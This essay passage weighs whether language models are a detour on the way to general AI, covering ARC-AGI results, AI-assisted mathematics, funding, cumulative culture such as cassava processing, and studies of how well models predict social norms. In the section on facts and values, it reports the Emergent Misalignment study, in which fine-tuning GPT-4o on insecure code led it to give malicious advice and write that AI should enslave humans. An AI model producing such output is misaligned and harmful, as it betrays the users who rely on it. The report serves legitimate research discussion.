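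*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different worry, that the tests measure skill at one kind of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. If so, both a perfect score and the earlier years of failure are weaker evidence about general intelligence than they seem. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra a general intelligence, because the games are small worlds with fixed rules and clear endings. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. AI systems took about five years to beat the first test, little more than a year to beat the second and under six months to beat the third. That record can't show that they will beat the fourth, but it is a poor basis for claiming that language models have hit a limit.

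### What produced the scores

Next-token prediction alone was not enough to do well on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest pretrained models still did badly on them in March 2026 unless they could reason before answering. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet described o3 as searching through possible programs, written as chains of reasoning in ordinary language. The pretrained network guides the search towards promising programs. Even so, a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens and cost thousands of dollars.

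Later systems also write ordinary computer code. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a system in which a language model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against the moves so far, and uses the program to plan its next moves. This raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on the public games to about 99 per cent without changing the models' weights. However, the public games are easier than the hidden ones, and the researchers reran the games with the lowest scores using the stronger model and kept the better score. The method is close to LeCun's kind of planning, except that a language model wrote the world model.

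Reinforcement learning helped too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's abilities to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't specify how much each contributed. Frieder used weights from reinforcement learning in one of his selected entries on each track. He also had separate agents write and test programs for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle before another agent revised the answers. He concluded that no single component explained the result.

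Some systems can solve ARC puzzles without training on text. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Vakde, describes a small transformer that trained for an hour and a half on the puzzles alone and solved 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a network of 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the same test. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that uses no neural network. It searches for the shortest set of rules that explains the examples, and it solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. These results show how much a specialised system can do with little data, but these systems were built for grid puzzles, whereas GPT-6 Astra uses much the same network to solve the puzzles, write software and browse the web.

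The critics and their opponents disagree about whether such systems still count as language models. The ARC Prize Foundation calls them large reasoning models and says they became able to handle new problems when developers added reasoning. Marcus argued in 2025 that systems that reason using a code interpreter vindicated his call for symbolic methods. Both can fairly say that a model trained only to predict the next token was not enough. But if a model no longer counts as a language model once it is trained to reason or allowed to run code, the claim that language models are a dead end no longer applies to anything the leading companies sell.

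### New mathematics and the problem of generalisation

In 2026 AI systems also solved problems that, unlike designed puzzles, had no known answer. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). Paul Erdős posed the conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, in 1946. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures of analysis. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) includes a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, then proved the Riemann hypothesis,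 a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

These results rule out the simplest proposed limit, that a language model can only recombine answers it has seen. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, because a mathematician worked on it throughout.

All of these systems started with centuries of human mathematics, learned from their training text. Reinforcement learning could make them better at using it because mathematical answers can be checked, and search let them try many approaches to one problem. A system that began without human data, such as the one Silver's company plans, would first have to reinvent complex analysis or something that served the same purpose.

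*ARC-AGI-3* gives two conditions under which reasoning models can automate a field: the pretrained model must know the field well enough, and there must be an exact way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Mathematics meets both. The foundation finds the first condition strange, because people can reason about things they know little about. In April 2026 it also wrote that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach. The unit distance result, which came the following month, may not amount to a new paradigm, but it makes the claimed limit look much less certain. The limit that remains mostly concerns fields where nobody can check the answer and problems that nobody has yet stated clearly.

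Sutskever describes the weakness more generally. In November 2025 he told Patel that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, while a friend who practises for only 100 hours has the better career. Marcus, in *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste*, took the interview as an admission that scaling was running out, as he had predicted. But Sutskever soon added that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, though something important would still be missing. Better scores alone can't prove him wrong, because he expects them.

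ARC Prize's results give him some support. In November 2026 a model called Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but scored only 2.55 per cent on the games in ARC-AGI-3. A DeepSeek model scored 78.1 per cent and 5.81 per cent. A person that good at the puzzles would surely do better at the games. Memory settings may explain part of the gap, and the best models have closed it. But nobody outside the companies can tell whether those models closed it by generalising better or by being trained on more kinds of task.

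### What AI researchers expect

The survey that critics cite most often appeared in March 2025 in the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of its 475 respondents, about two-thirds of whom were academics, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

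That is a large majority, but the question was about scaling up, not about language models as such. Someone who expected general AI to need a language model with better memory and more reinforcement learning could truthfully answer "unlikely". The sample was small, and people chose whether to answer. Above all, the survey predates the mathematical results and every model that has done well on ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3, so it records what researchers thought of the methods of 2024.

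*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but didn't ask about methods. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Researchers can consistently expect general AI in their lifetimes and doubt that scaling will produce it, since they may expect somebody to invent the missing part.

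### Money, talent and openness

Chollet made the strongest claim about lost time. In a 2024 interview with Patel, he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards general AI by five to ten years, partly by ending the open publication of leading research and partly by setting off enthusiasm for language models that left little room for anything else. Marcus estimates the loss at roughly a trillion dollars and several years. He calls the dollar figure a back-of-the-envelope estimate and says that much of the money went on Nvidia chips and salaries, some of which reached $100 million a year.

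The difference in funding is enormous. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment and Anthropic announced $30 billion. LeCun's AMI Labs raised about $1 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*) and Ineffable raised $1.1 billion. Together they raised about one dollar for every $66 that the two language-model companies announced that month. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $740 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Early in the year, Quartz described world models as a side bet.

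These sums overstate what other research lost. Most of the money pays for running products that people use, not for the search for general AI, and a data centre can train either a world model or a language model. Marcus was also writing in late 2025, when he could say that building ever larger models had never solved the core problems of reasoning and planning. A year later that claim is much harder to defend, and part of the trillion dollars he cites has paid for improvements in reasoning and planning that he thought it couldn't buy.

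The loss of talent is easier to believe, because a new approach may need a few dozen excellent people more than it needs billions of dollars. Meta is the clearest case. It had one of the strongest groups working on world models, but in 2025 it organised its pursuit of "superintelligence" around language models and put Alexandr Wang, who had built a data-labelling company, in charge. LeCun left later that year. He has an obvious commercial interest in claiming that his rivals are on the wrong path, and they have one in denying it, but he was making the same argument long before he had that interest.

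Chollet is right that the field has become less open. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out even the model's size, and outsiders still can't reconstruct how the leading models were trained to reason. But some research has remained open. ARC Prize requires winners to publish their code, and Frieder built his entry on Qwen, a language model that anyone can download. After he compressed it, the model ran on a single graphics card for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Researchers outside the big companies have lost access to the best methods, but they have gained free models that no university could have afforded to train.

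### Language models as research assistants

Even if language models are a detour, they may still save time if they speed up later research. Patel expects them to help build whatever replaces them, and there is now evidence that they speed up at least one kind of AI research. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

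A field moving at double speed gains an extra year of progress each year. If Chollet's estimate of a five-to-ten-year delay were right and the doubling applied to the whole search for general AI, language models would make up for the delay in five to ten years. It would take less time if the speed-up kept growing.

The second "if" is very uncertain, because METR measured how fast one company was improving language models, not how fast researchers were finding an alternative. AI assistants are well suited to improving an existing model, which involves many experiments with a clear score. Finding a successor may depend more on judging which idea deserves years of work before any score looks good. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had reached its internal threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but said it had based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed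 from current ones.

The assessment also illustrates Chollet's complaint about secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. If language models speed up research, the companies that own the best models will benefit first, and will probably use them to build more language models.

Still, language models already help with some research on other approaches. Case and Danger built their symbolic program to find out how far AI could get without deep learning, and they acknowledge Claude's help with the code and the research.

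### The history nobody can observe

Measuring how much language models have held back other research would mean comparing today's world with one in which the same money and people had gone to something else. Nobody can run that experiment, and the usual substitutes, such as the comparisons economists can sometimes make between a region that adopted a policy and one that didn't, don't work well here. AI research is a single international field whose members read the same papers, buy the same chips and move between the same companies, so language models have affected every part of it.

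Investors put the money into AI because ChatGPT had shown them a product that millions of people wanted. Without language models, much of it might have gone into property or cryptocurrency instead of other AI research, and LeCun and Silver might have found it harder to raise a billion dollars each. But a smaller field with less excitement around it might have kept more of its best people on difficult problems that had no obvious product. Both are plausible, so language models may have either helped or held back other research.

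A later success for one of the alternatives would not settle the matter either. If AMI Labs or Ineffable builds a general system in 2030, it will have used chips that companies developed to meet the demand that language models created, and probably code that language models wrote.

The claim that language models set research back by years would be strongest if the missing idea turned out to be old and could have run cheaply on the computers of 2018. Oak Lab's work could come close to showing this. In 1992, Sutton published a method for learning step sizes. If such methods turn out to cure forgetting, the field did neglect something important, but it had done so for almost thirty years before language models attracted serious money.

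## Knowledge that no single learner could rediscover

When Patel compares text to fossil fuel, he treats human data as a way to get started. But the anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected cases that suggest some knowledge can, in practice, only come from other people. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that our species owes its success less to individual cleverness than to cumulative culture, which is knowledge that grows over generations beyond what one person could discover.

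### Cassava, seals and lost expeditions

Bitter cassava, a root that feeds many people in the tropics, releases cyanide when grated or chewed. In Henrich's account, the Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them.

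A cook might experiment to find out which of these steps she needs. Badly prepared cassava tastes bitter and can cause vomiting, and boiling the roots may be enough to prevent both. She would reasonably conclude that boiling works and skip the other steps, saving hours of labour. But some of the poison would remain, and over the years it could damage her thyroid and nerves. To discover her mistake, she would have to connect her weak legs with a step she had dropped thousands of meals earlier.

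The number of possible recipes makes her task even harder. Suppose the procedure has eight steps that a cook could keep or leave out, and that harm takes ten years to show. There are 2⁸, or 256, versions, so a family that tried them one at a time would need 2,560 years. Temporal difference learning, Sutton's method for learning from signs of progress before the final result, wouldn't help the cook, because the early signs of a milder taste, no vomiting and a free afternoon all favour the dangerous shortcut.

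Henrich thinks people solve such problems by copying the whole procedure from healthy or respected elders, including the steps that seem pointless. Families who copy carelessly do worse, fewer people imitate them, and the safer version spreads without anyone knowing about cyanide. Nobody recorded this process in the Amazon, but the crop's later history fits his account. Portuguese traders took cassava to Africa centuries ago without the Amazonian methods. Many African communities developed their own good methods, such as soaking the roots for several days, but outbreaks of konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs, still occur where drought or war leads people to shorten the soaking.

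A learner doesn't always have to inherit the recipe. A chemist with a test kit could find the cyanide in an afternoon, and an AI system with a laboratory might do the same, but the chemist would be relying on chemistry that other people worked out over several centuries.

Patel asked Sutton about another of Henrich's cases, Arctic seal hunting. In winter an Inuit hunter has to find a breathing hole in the sea ice, tell by its smell whether a seal still uses it, and wait beside it for an animal he can't see. He strikes with a harpoon whose head comes off inside the seal but stays tied to a line. There is no wood, so he needs a lamp that burns seal fat to cook the meat. A beginner who fails finds out quickly, unlike the cassava cook, but he is then hungry and has few chances to try again.

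Some European explorers had to try to survive in such places without local knowledge. In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. His men had tinned food, well-stocked libraries and some of the best equipment of their time, but none of them came home. Netsilik Inuit families had long lived in the same region. Franklin's crews were much larger than an Inuit band, however, so hunting might not have fed them all even if they had known how. Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to dress in furs and drive dogs, and later completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

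The Australian explorers Robert Burke and William Wills learned something from local people, but not enough. In 1861 they ran out of food at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people gave them cakes of nardoo, a fern. The explorers began gathering and grinding it themselves, but they apparently didn't learn to prepare the flour with plenty of water, which reduces an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. They ate large amounts of nardoo, grew weaker and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

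### How a tradition gets into a network

People can learn a procedure from writing without ever meeting anyone who uses it. Suppose a language model's training text includes an instruction to grate bitter roots and leave the pulp to stand for two days. To predict the last word well, the network has to learn that the wait takes days, not minutes. A second document describes the symptoms of cyanide poisoning, and a third reports konzo in a village that had shortened its soaking. The same weights have to predict all three documents, and one way to do this well is to represent what connects them. The model may then be able to answer a question that doesn't appear in those words in any document, such as whether boiling makes a bitter root safe. It may even explain why the pulp has to stand for two days, which the people who developed the method didn't know.

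The statistician Cosma Shalizi describes this process in terms of tradition. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), he points out that much of any culture consists of formulas and templates. For example, scientific papers within a field nearly all have the same layout, so a reader can quickly find which chemicals the researchers used. People pick up such formulas by immersing themselves in examples, often without being able to state them. A network trained to reproduce the patterns of text also learns these formulas, including ones that nobody has spelled out. In his talk *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), Shalizi calls the result "mechanized/prosthetic tradition".

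Shalizi borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which dies with its owner, and intellect, the stock of habits and symbols that a community hands down. The alphabet, which belongs to intellect, took great intelligence to invent, but millions of people who could never have invented it learn it easily. Shalizi thinks language models give access to stored intellect but not to creative intelligence.

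However, next-token training doesn't filter a tradition for safety. Sweet varieties of cassava need only peeling and thorough cooking, and recipes for them are common. A model that learned mainly from those recipes could tell someone with a bitter root to boil it for half an hour. Developers can correct such answers in later training, but only if somebody notices them.

### Libraries, markets and minds

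Farrell and colleagues build a general theory on this kind of inheritance, grouping language models with print and markets. They call the models cultural technologies because the models pass on what people have found out, and social technologies because the models also reorganise it, as markets and bureaucracies do. Someone buying tin doesn't need to know about a flooded mine or a new factory, because the price already reflects both. A price leaves out nearly everything about its causes and is useful for that reason. In the same way, a person who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on thousands of earlier applicants' letters without reading them.

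In their view, such technologies work only because people also observe a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and form new goals. They argue that language models lack these abilities, but accept that some other artificial system might have them one day.

Both sides of the dispute can use this theory. LeCun and Sutton can cite its claim that language models are not early versions of minds. Patel can cite its account of what the models hold, since a library is useful to scientists even though it can't think, and a future mind would presumably benefit from one as much as we do.

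The theory's account of what language models are has held up better than its account of what they are not. Shalizi wrote in April 2025 that language models are not reasoning or planning systems, and that asking one to act as an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. That may fairly describe how the output arises. But agents built on language models now test hypotheses about unfamiliar games, revise them and win, and a model has disproved a conjecture that had been open for 80 years. A system can be a cultural technology and still do some of what Farrell and colleagues attribute only to agents. Their classification explains where much of a model's knowledge came from, but it can't establish what the model is unable to do.

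Scholars also disagree about whether a cultural technology needs contact with the world. In a post excerpted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell contrasts the views of Gopnik and Leif Weatherby. Gopnik holds that models can't innovate usefully without such contact, while Weatherby treats language as a system whose most important properties don't depend on the world it describes. Weatherby's view is easier to accept for a sonnet or a job application than for a cassava recipe, which can be well written and still leave the cassava poisonous.

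In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi extend the theory by asking who gains and who loses from how a technology simplifies things. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a higher grade, and kept the profit. Farmers felt robbed by the system but found it hard to explain how it worked. Farrell and Shalizi argue that language models simplify too, and that training them for good results on average makes them worse in rare situations. People about whom little has been written are therefore likely to get worse answers, possibly without warning.

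### Teapots, rulers and children

The claim that language models pass on knowledge but can't add to it can be tested experimentally. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2024), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, gave children, adults and language models problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, which goes with a compass but wouldn't help, a teapot with a round base, and a stove. Participants chose the object that would do the job in the "innovation" test, and the one that goes best with a compass in the "imitation" test. Random guessing would score 33 per cent on either test.

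| | Imitation | Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| Flan-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Adults did better at innovation than at imitation, but every model did worse. The oldest OpenAI model hardly ever chose the teapot. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik conclude that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough to find new uses for tools, because that requires a model to look past the words that usually occur together.

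Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, object that the adults outscored the children by more than the children outscored GPT-4, yet nobody concludes that children can't innovate. Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems, each with two tempting wrong answers to make it harder. People chose correctly 88.2 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 86.0 per cent when the prompt told it to assess every object before choosing, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-3.5 scored about 50 per cent. In a problem about carrying water, GPT-4o chose a swimming cap every time, while GPT-3.5 tended to reject it because swimming caps keep water out, and missed that an upturned cap would keep water in.

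With nine objects to choose from, people still scored higher than GPT-4o, at 79 per cent to 71. Both GPT models also failed one of the original problems, which 80 per cent of people solved. The task was to choose something to cut a cucumber into cubes, and the correct answer was a ruler. The models usually picked a peeler, and their answers included the objection that a ruler isn't sharp. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that without having handled a cucumber, it may be hard to learn how little sharpness is needed to cut it.

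More recent models did badly on a more detailed test, *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026). It gave ten models about 14,000 household problems and asked which part of which object to use, such as the tip of a key to open a sealed box. On average, the models picked the right object 51 per cent of the time, but the right object and part only 19 per cent. They did better when the unusual use was a fairly common one, as Farrell and colleagues would expect. But GPT-5.2 had written both the problems and the answers, and it matched the answer key only 18 per cent of the time when it took the test, so many of the "wrong" answers may have been reasonable alternatives.

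Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik also describe experiments with a machine that lights up when someone places certain blocks, called blickets, on it. Sometimes one block is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Four-year-olds worked out the principle by playing with the machine. ChatGPT and two Google models failed to find it when they received the children's observations in words. Standard reinforcement learning programs struggled too, even after extensive practice on machines of this kind. Trial and error with a reward therefore didn't automatically produce the children's ability, although the experiments are often taken as evidence for learning from experience. Language models have since improved at discovering rules through action, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show.

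People are also less inventive than the teapot test implies. The test only requires choosing an object, and making one is much harder. Research reviewed in *Imitation by combination* found that children under seven are excellent at copying how someone makes a tool but can't invent the same tool. San children in southern Africa, who have few commercial toys and more reason to make their own, were also poor inventors. Even adults seldom invent anything when the task is complex. So a machine that matched one person's inventiveness but inherited no knowledge from others would probably not get far.

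### Could agents build up their own culture?

Sutton told Patel that he agrees with Henrich's account of seal hunting, but that culture is a small addition to the trial-and-error learning we share with other animals. He called language "just a small veneer on the surface" and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. In a later interview with Sequoia Capital, he called language and learning from others extremely important, though he still thought the difference between people and other animals was one of degree.

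Sequoia's Alfred Lin answered that the human brain has hardly changed in 10,000 years, and Sutton agreed that it is "fundamentally the same machine". Someone from that time could not have built a rocket, so the difference must lie mostly in the knowledge we have inherited. But Sutton also has a point, because inherited knowledge is useless without a capable learner. A squirrel would learn nothing from books, and Sutton wants to build a machine that could learn from them, though that machine would still need knowledge to inherit.

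Javed's more practical reply was that agents should learn from experience, and that "part of their experience would be getting exposed to our culture". An agent could read the cassava recipe, measure the cyanide and correct the recipe if it was wrong. This idea is attractive, but accepting it means giving up much of the case against text. The agent would first have to learn to read, and an obvious way to do so is to predict the next word and check it against the page. Javed would then be keeping text as training data, and perhaps next-token prediction as well.

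An older robotics project shows how instruction can spare a learner trial and error. Connell (2018), in *Extensible Grounding of Speech for Robot Instruction*, describes ELI, a robot that learned new nouns and verbs from a person's speech and gestures. Connell notes that nobody learns to cook macaroni and cheese by experiment, because somebody tells them how. A robot that hears only "Bad dog!" has to search through everything it might have done wrong, even though its owner usually knows exactly what the mistake was. But ELI could learn from instruction only because its makers had already programmed it to interpret simple English and recognise objects.

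Sutton's best reply is that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, but a digital agent's makers could train it once and copy what it learned into the next one. He told Patel that this saving would matter much more than learning from people. If relearning some body of knowledge cost a billion dollars and a million robots used it, the cost per robot would be $1,000, which might be a fair price for knowledge free of human mistakes.

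Copying lets many agents share a discovery, but somebody still has to make it. With enough agents, a developer could test all 256 cassava recipes at once and finish in ten years instead of 2,560, but the test would still need 256 groups of people to eat the results. Copying also helps language models at least as much as their rivals, since developers already pretrain a model once and run the same weights for millions of users.

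Cumulative culture grows because people combine what they learn from many others, which copying alone doesn't achieve. Sutton imagines an agent trying to combine knowledge by sending copies of itself to study different subjects and then taking what they learn back into its own mind. He warns that you could "lose your mind this way", because the imported material might contain something like a virus or change the agent's goals. Text transfers knowledge more slowly than copying weights does, but it is safer in this respect because a reader can consider a claim and reject it.

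Artificial agents can pass on skills without text. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents in a simulated landscape where they earned rewards by visiting coloured spheres in the right order. A second player knew the order but sometimes disappeared partway through. The agents learned to follow this expert and to remember the route after the expert had gone. They could also learn a route from a human player, although they had trained without human data.

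Cook, Lu and colleagues went further in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) by letting each generation of agents watch the one before it and then improve on it. After several generations, the agents did better than agents given the same total experience in a single lifetime, which is a simple form of cumulative culture. But the tasks were ones like remembering a sequence, visiting goals in order and finding a short route between points. A repeating circuit of five spheres has at most 24 possible orders, and an agent finds out at once when it has made a mistake. These experiments support Sutton's belief that agents could develop a culture of their own, but their tasks are far easier than a problem like cassava.

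### What nobody wrote down

Text doesn't hold all of human culture. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. He found that no group succeeded from written instructions alone, and that those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Some of what the builders knew seemed too obvious to mention, and some they didn't know they knew. Sutton's remark that nobody can tell another person how to move her muscles applies to skills like these, as does the problem of the ruler and the cucumber.

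Burke and Wills show how dangerous such an omission can be. An observer might truthfully write that the Yandruwandha grind nardoo into flour and bake it into cakes. A model could learn that sentence and still pass on the mistake that helped kill the two men. Video of the whole preparation would be better, and a robot working beside an experienced cook might do better still. This is a strong reason to add other kinds of data to text but a weaker reason to remove text, since the video wouldn't show the enzyme.

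The written record is also uneven. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have little published text, and many people have never written down what they know about their plants, animals or weather. The Tukanoan method is in print partly because the anthropologist Darna Dufour went to the Amazon and studied how women there prepared cassava. A machine that learned only from its own sensors would also miss this unwritten knowledge, unless it lived with the people who have it and they chose to share it.

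Even when someone writes such knowledge down, writers with more readers may discredit it. In 1854 the explorer John Rae reported Inuit testimony that the last men of Franklin's expedition had starved and eaten their dead. Charles Dickens attacked the witnesses' reliability in his popular magazine. Researchers later found knife marks on the bones that supported the testimony.

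## What language models know about social norms

A social norm is a shared expectation about what people should do in a situation, which they uphold by approving and disapproving of one another. Much of that approval and disapproval ends up in writing. People complain about neighbours, praise colleagues, make excuses for friends and ask strangers online whether they were wrong to skip a wedding. They are far more open about one another's behaviour than the laser builders Harry Collins studied were about their work, since the laser builders left out of their papers much that seemed too obvious to mention.

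### How judgments get into a model

Suppose a training document says, "My brother answered his phone during the eulogy, and afterwards my aunt refused to speak to him." A network can predict the last three words more easily if it represents the fact that mourners expect silence. The same knowledge helps it predict the brother's apology, an advice column about funerals and a scene in a novel, even if none of these documents states the rule.

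Excuses are especially informative about social norms. The excuse "I only opened her letter because I thought it was from the hospital" reveals a rule against opening other people's post and a circumstance in which the writer hopes to be forgiven for breaking it. The replies show whether readers accept that circumstance as an excuse.

Text covers some norms badly, though. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that people usually follow norms automatically, much as they follow habits. People rarely write, for example, that a dinner guest didn't read the host's bank statements. Such norms mostly appear in print when somebody breaks them, so a model may have to learn from a few accounts of violations what a child learns by seeing people follow the norm hundreds of times.

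Developers add more norms after pretraining by having raters score the model's answers and by writing principles for it to follow. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* that this later training has concentrated on broad principles such as harmlessness and neglected rules that depend on context. Recommending an evening in a bar is harmless in Dublin, but not in a place that prohibits alcohol.

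### Are facts and values separate?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have more or less any goal, including a pointless one such as making as many paperclips as possible. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn facts and values from the same sentences. Most writers condemn murder, so a model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly produce something like "morally wrong".

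His deeper argument is that any workable intelligence needs a sense of what is relevant, because there are too many possibilities to compute. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, forms, and no machine could list them all and score each one against a goal. In people, values supply this sense of relevance, so we notice the step we might trip over and ignore the pattern on the carpet. A model that learns to continue human text picks up this filter along with the facts. A machine with complete knowledge and an arbitrary goal would never get through the possibilities, because it would have no such filter.

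This may explain why models seldom suggest absurd things, but a sense of relevance doesn't make anyone good. A con artist, for example, knows what matters to a lonely widow. Models also train on crime novels, extremist forums and reports of fraud trials, and they lower their training penalty by predicting villains as accurately as heroes. Pretraining therefore gives a model knowledge of many people's values without committing it to any of them.

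*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues, supports half of Heylighen's argument. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and wrote that AI should enslave humans. This spread from code to other subjects would be surprising if the network stored its values separately. But the model remained highly capable while its conduct got much worse, as the orthogonality thesis allows.

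### Predicting what people find appropriate

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of normative knowledge, meaning knowledge of what people consider right, polite or forbidden. The study used 37 behaviours, each paired with 15 settings, for a total of 555 combinations such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. In 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each combination had about 40 ratings. Strimling and colleagues asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each combination, and took the mean of five estimates.

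GPT-4.5's estimates missed the average rating by 0.68 points, closer than any of the 555 people. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers, the only ratings people could give, GPT-4.5 still did better than 553 of them. With the same rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7 per cent of people, GPT-5 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 96 per cent.

The comparison favors the models, because they were estimating an average while the people were giving their own opinions. With about 40 ratings for each combination and a typical standard error of 0.32, individual ratings must have had a standard deviation of about two points (0.32 × √40). A person who honestly reported her own view would typically have been about 1.6 points from the average. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness expresses what someone thinks the shared standard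 is, not just her taste. They also suggest giving people the same task as the models, and people might do much better at it.

Even so, the accuracy is impressive. Someone who knew the true American average for every combination would still have missed the averages in this sample by about a quarter of a point, because it had only 40 raters. GPT-4.5's error was less than half a point larger.

The models' largest errors are informative too:

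| Behaviour | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.4 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Reading in class | 7.9 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Drinking water at a job interview | 5.4 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 7.4 |

Strimling and colleagues suspect that people asked about reading in church thought of hymns and scripture, while three of the models interpreted it as reading a novel. Mumbling sounds rude in general, but in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk. Films and books may show more kissing in cinemas than other cinemagoers would like. Some of these mistakes are about what the words describe, so a model could make them even if it has learned the norm.

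The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Across all 555 combinations, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together exactly. Comparing two models' answers is therefore a weaker check than comparing the answers of two people who grew up in different places.

Strimling and colleagues conclude that a system can learn to predict norms from language alone. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because all four models can process images and had learned from people's feedback as well as from text. But the feedback is unlikely to have included many ratings of behaviour such as belching in a lift, so most of the knowledge probably came from writing.

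### From sentences to scenes

EgoNormia, a test from 2025, uses video from cameras that people wore in daily life. Its 1,853 multiple-choice questions ask what the wearer should do next and why, covering norms such as privacy, politeness, safety and personal space. People answered about 92 per cent correctly. The best model scored 45 per cent in the first results. In later results, the best score was 54 per cent, or 65 per cent on a verified set of 200 questions.

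*EgoGapBench* (2026) helps explain the errors. It added a fifth option to 543 EgoNormia questions. When this option was an action from another video, two models answered 57.5 and 62.6 per cent of the questions correctly. When it was something that happened in the same video, their scores fell to 42.4 and 32.4 per cent, and they chose the added option 35 and 51.6 per cent of the time. The models often picked an action because it appeared in the video, even though it wasn't what the camera wearer should do.

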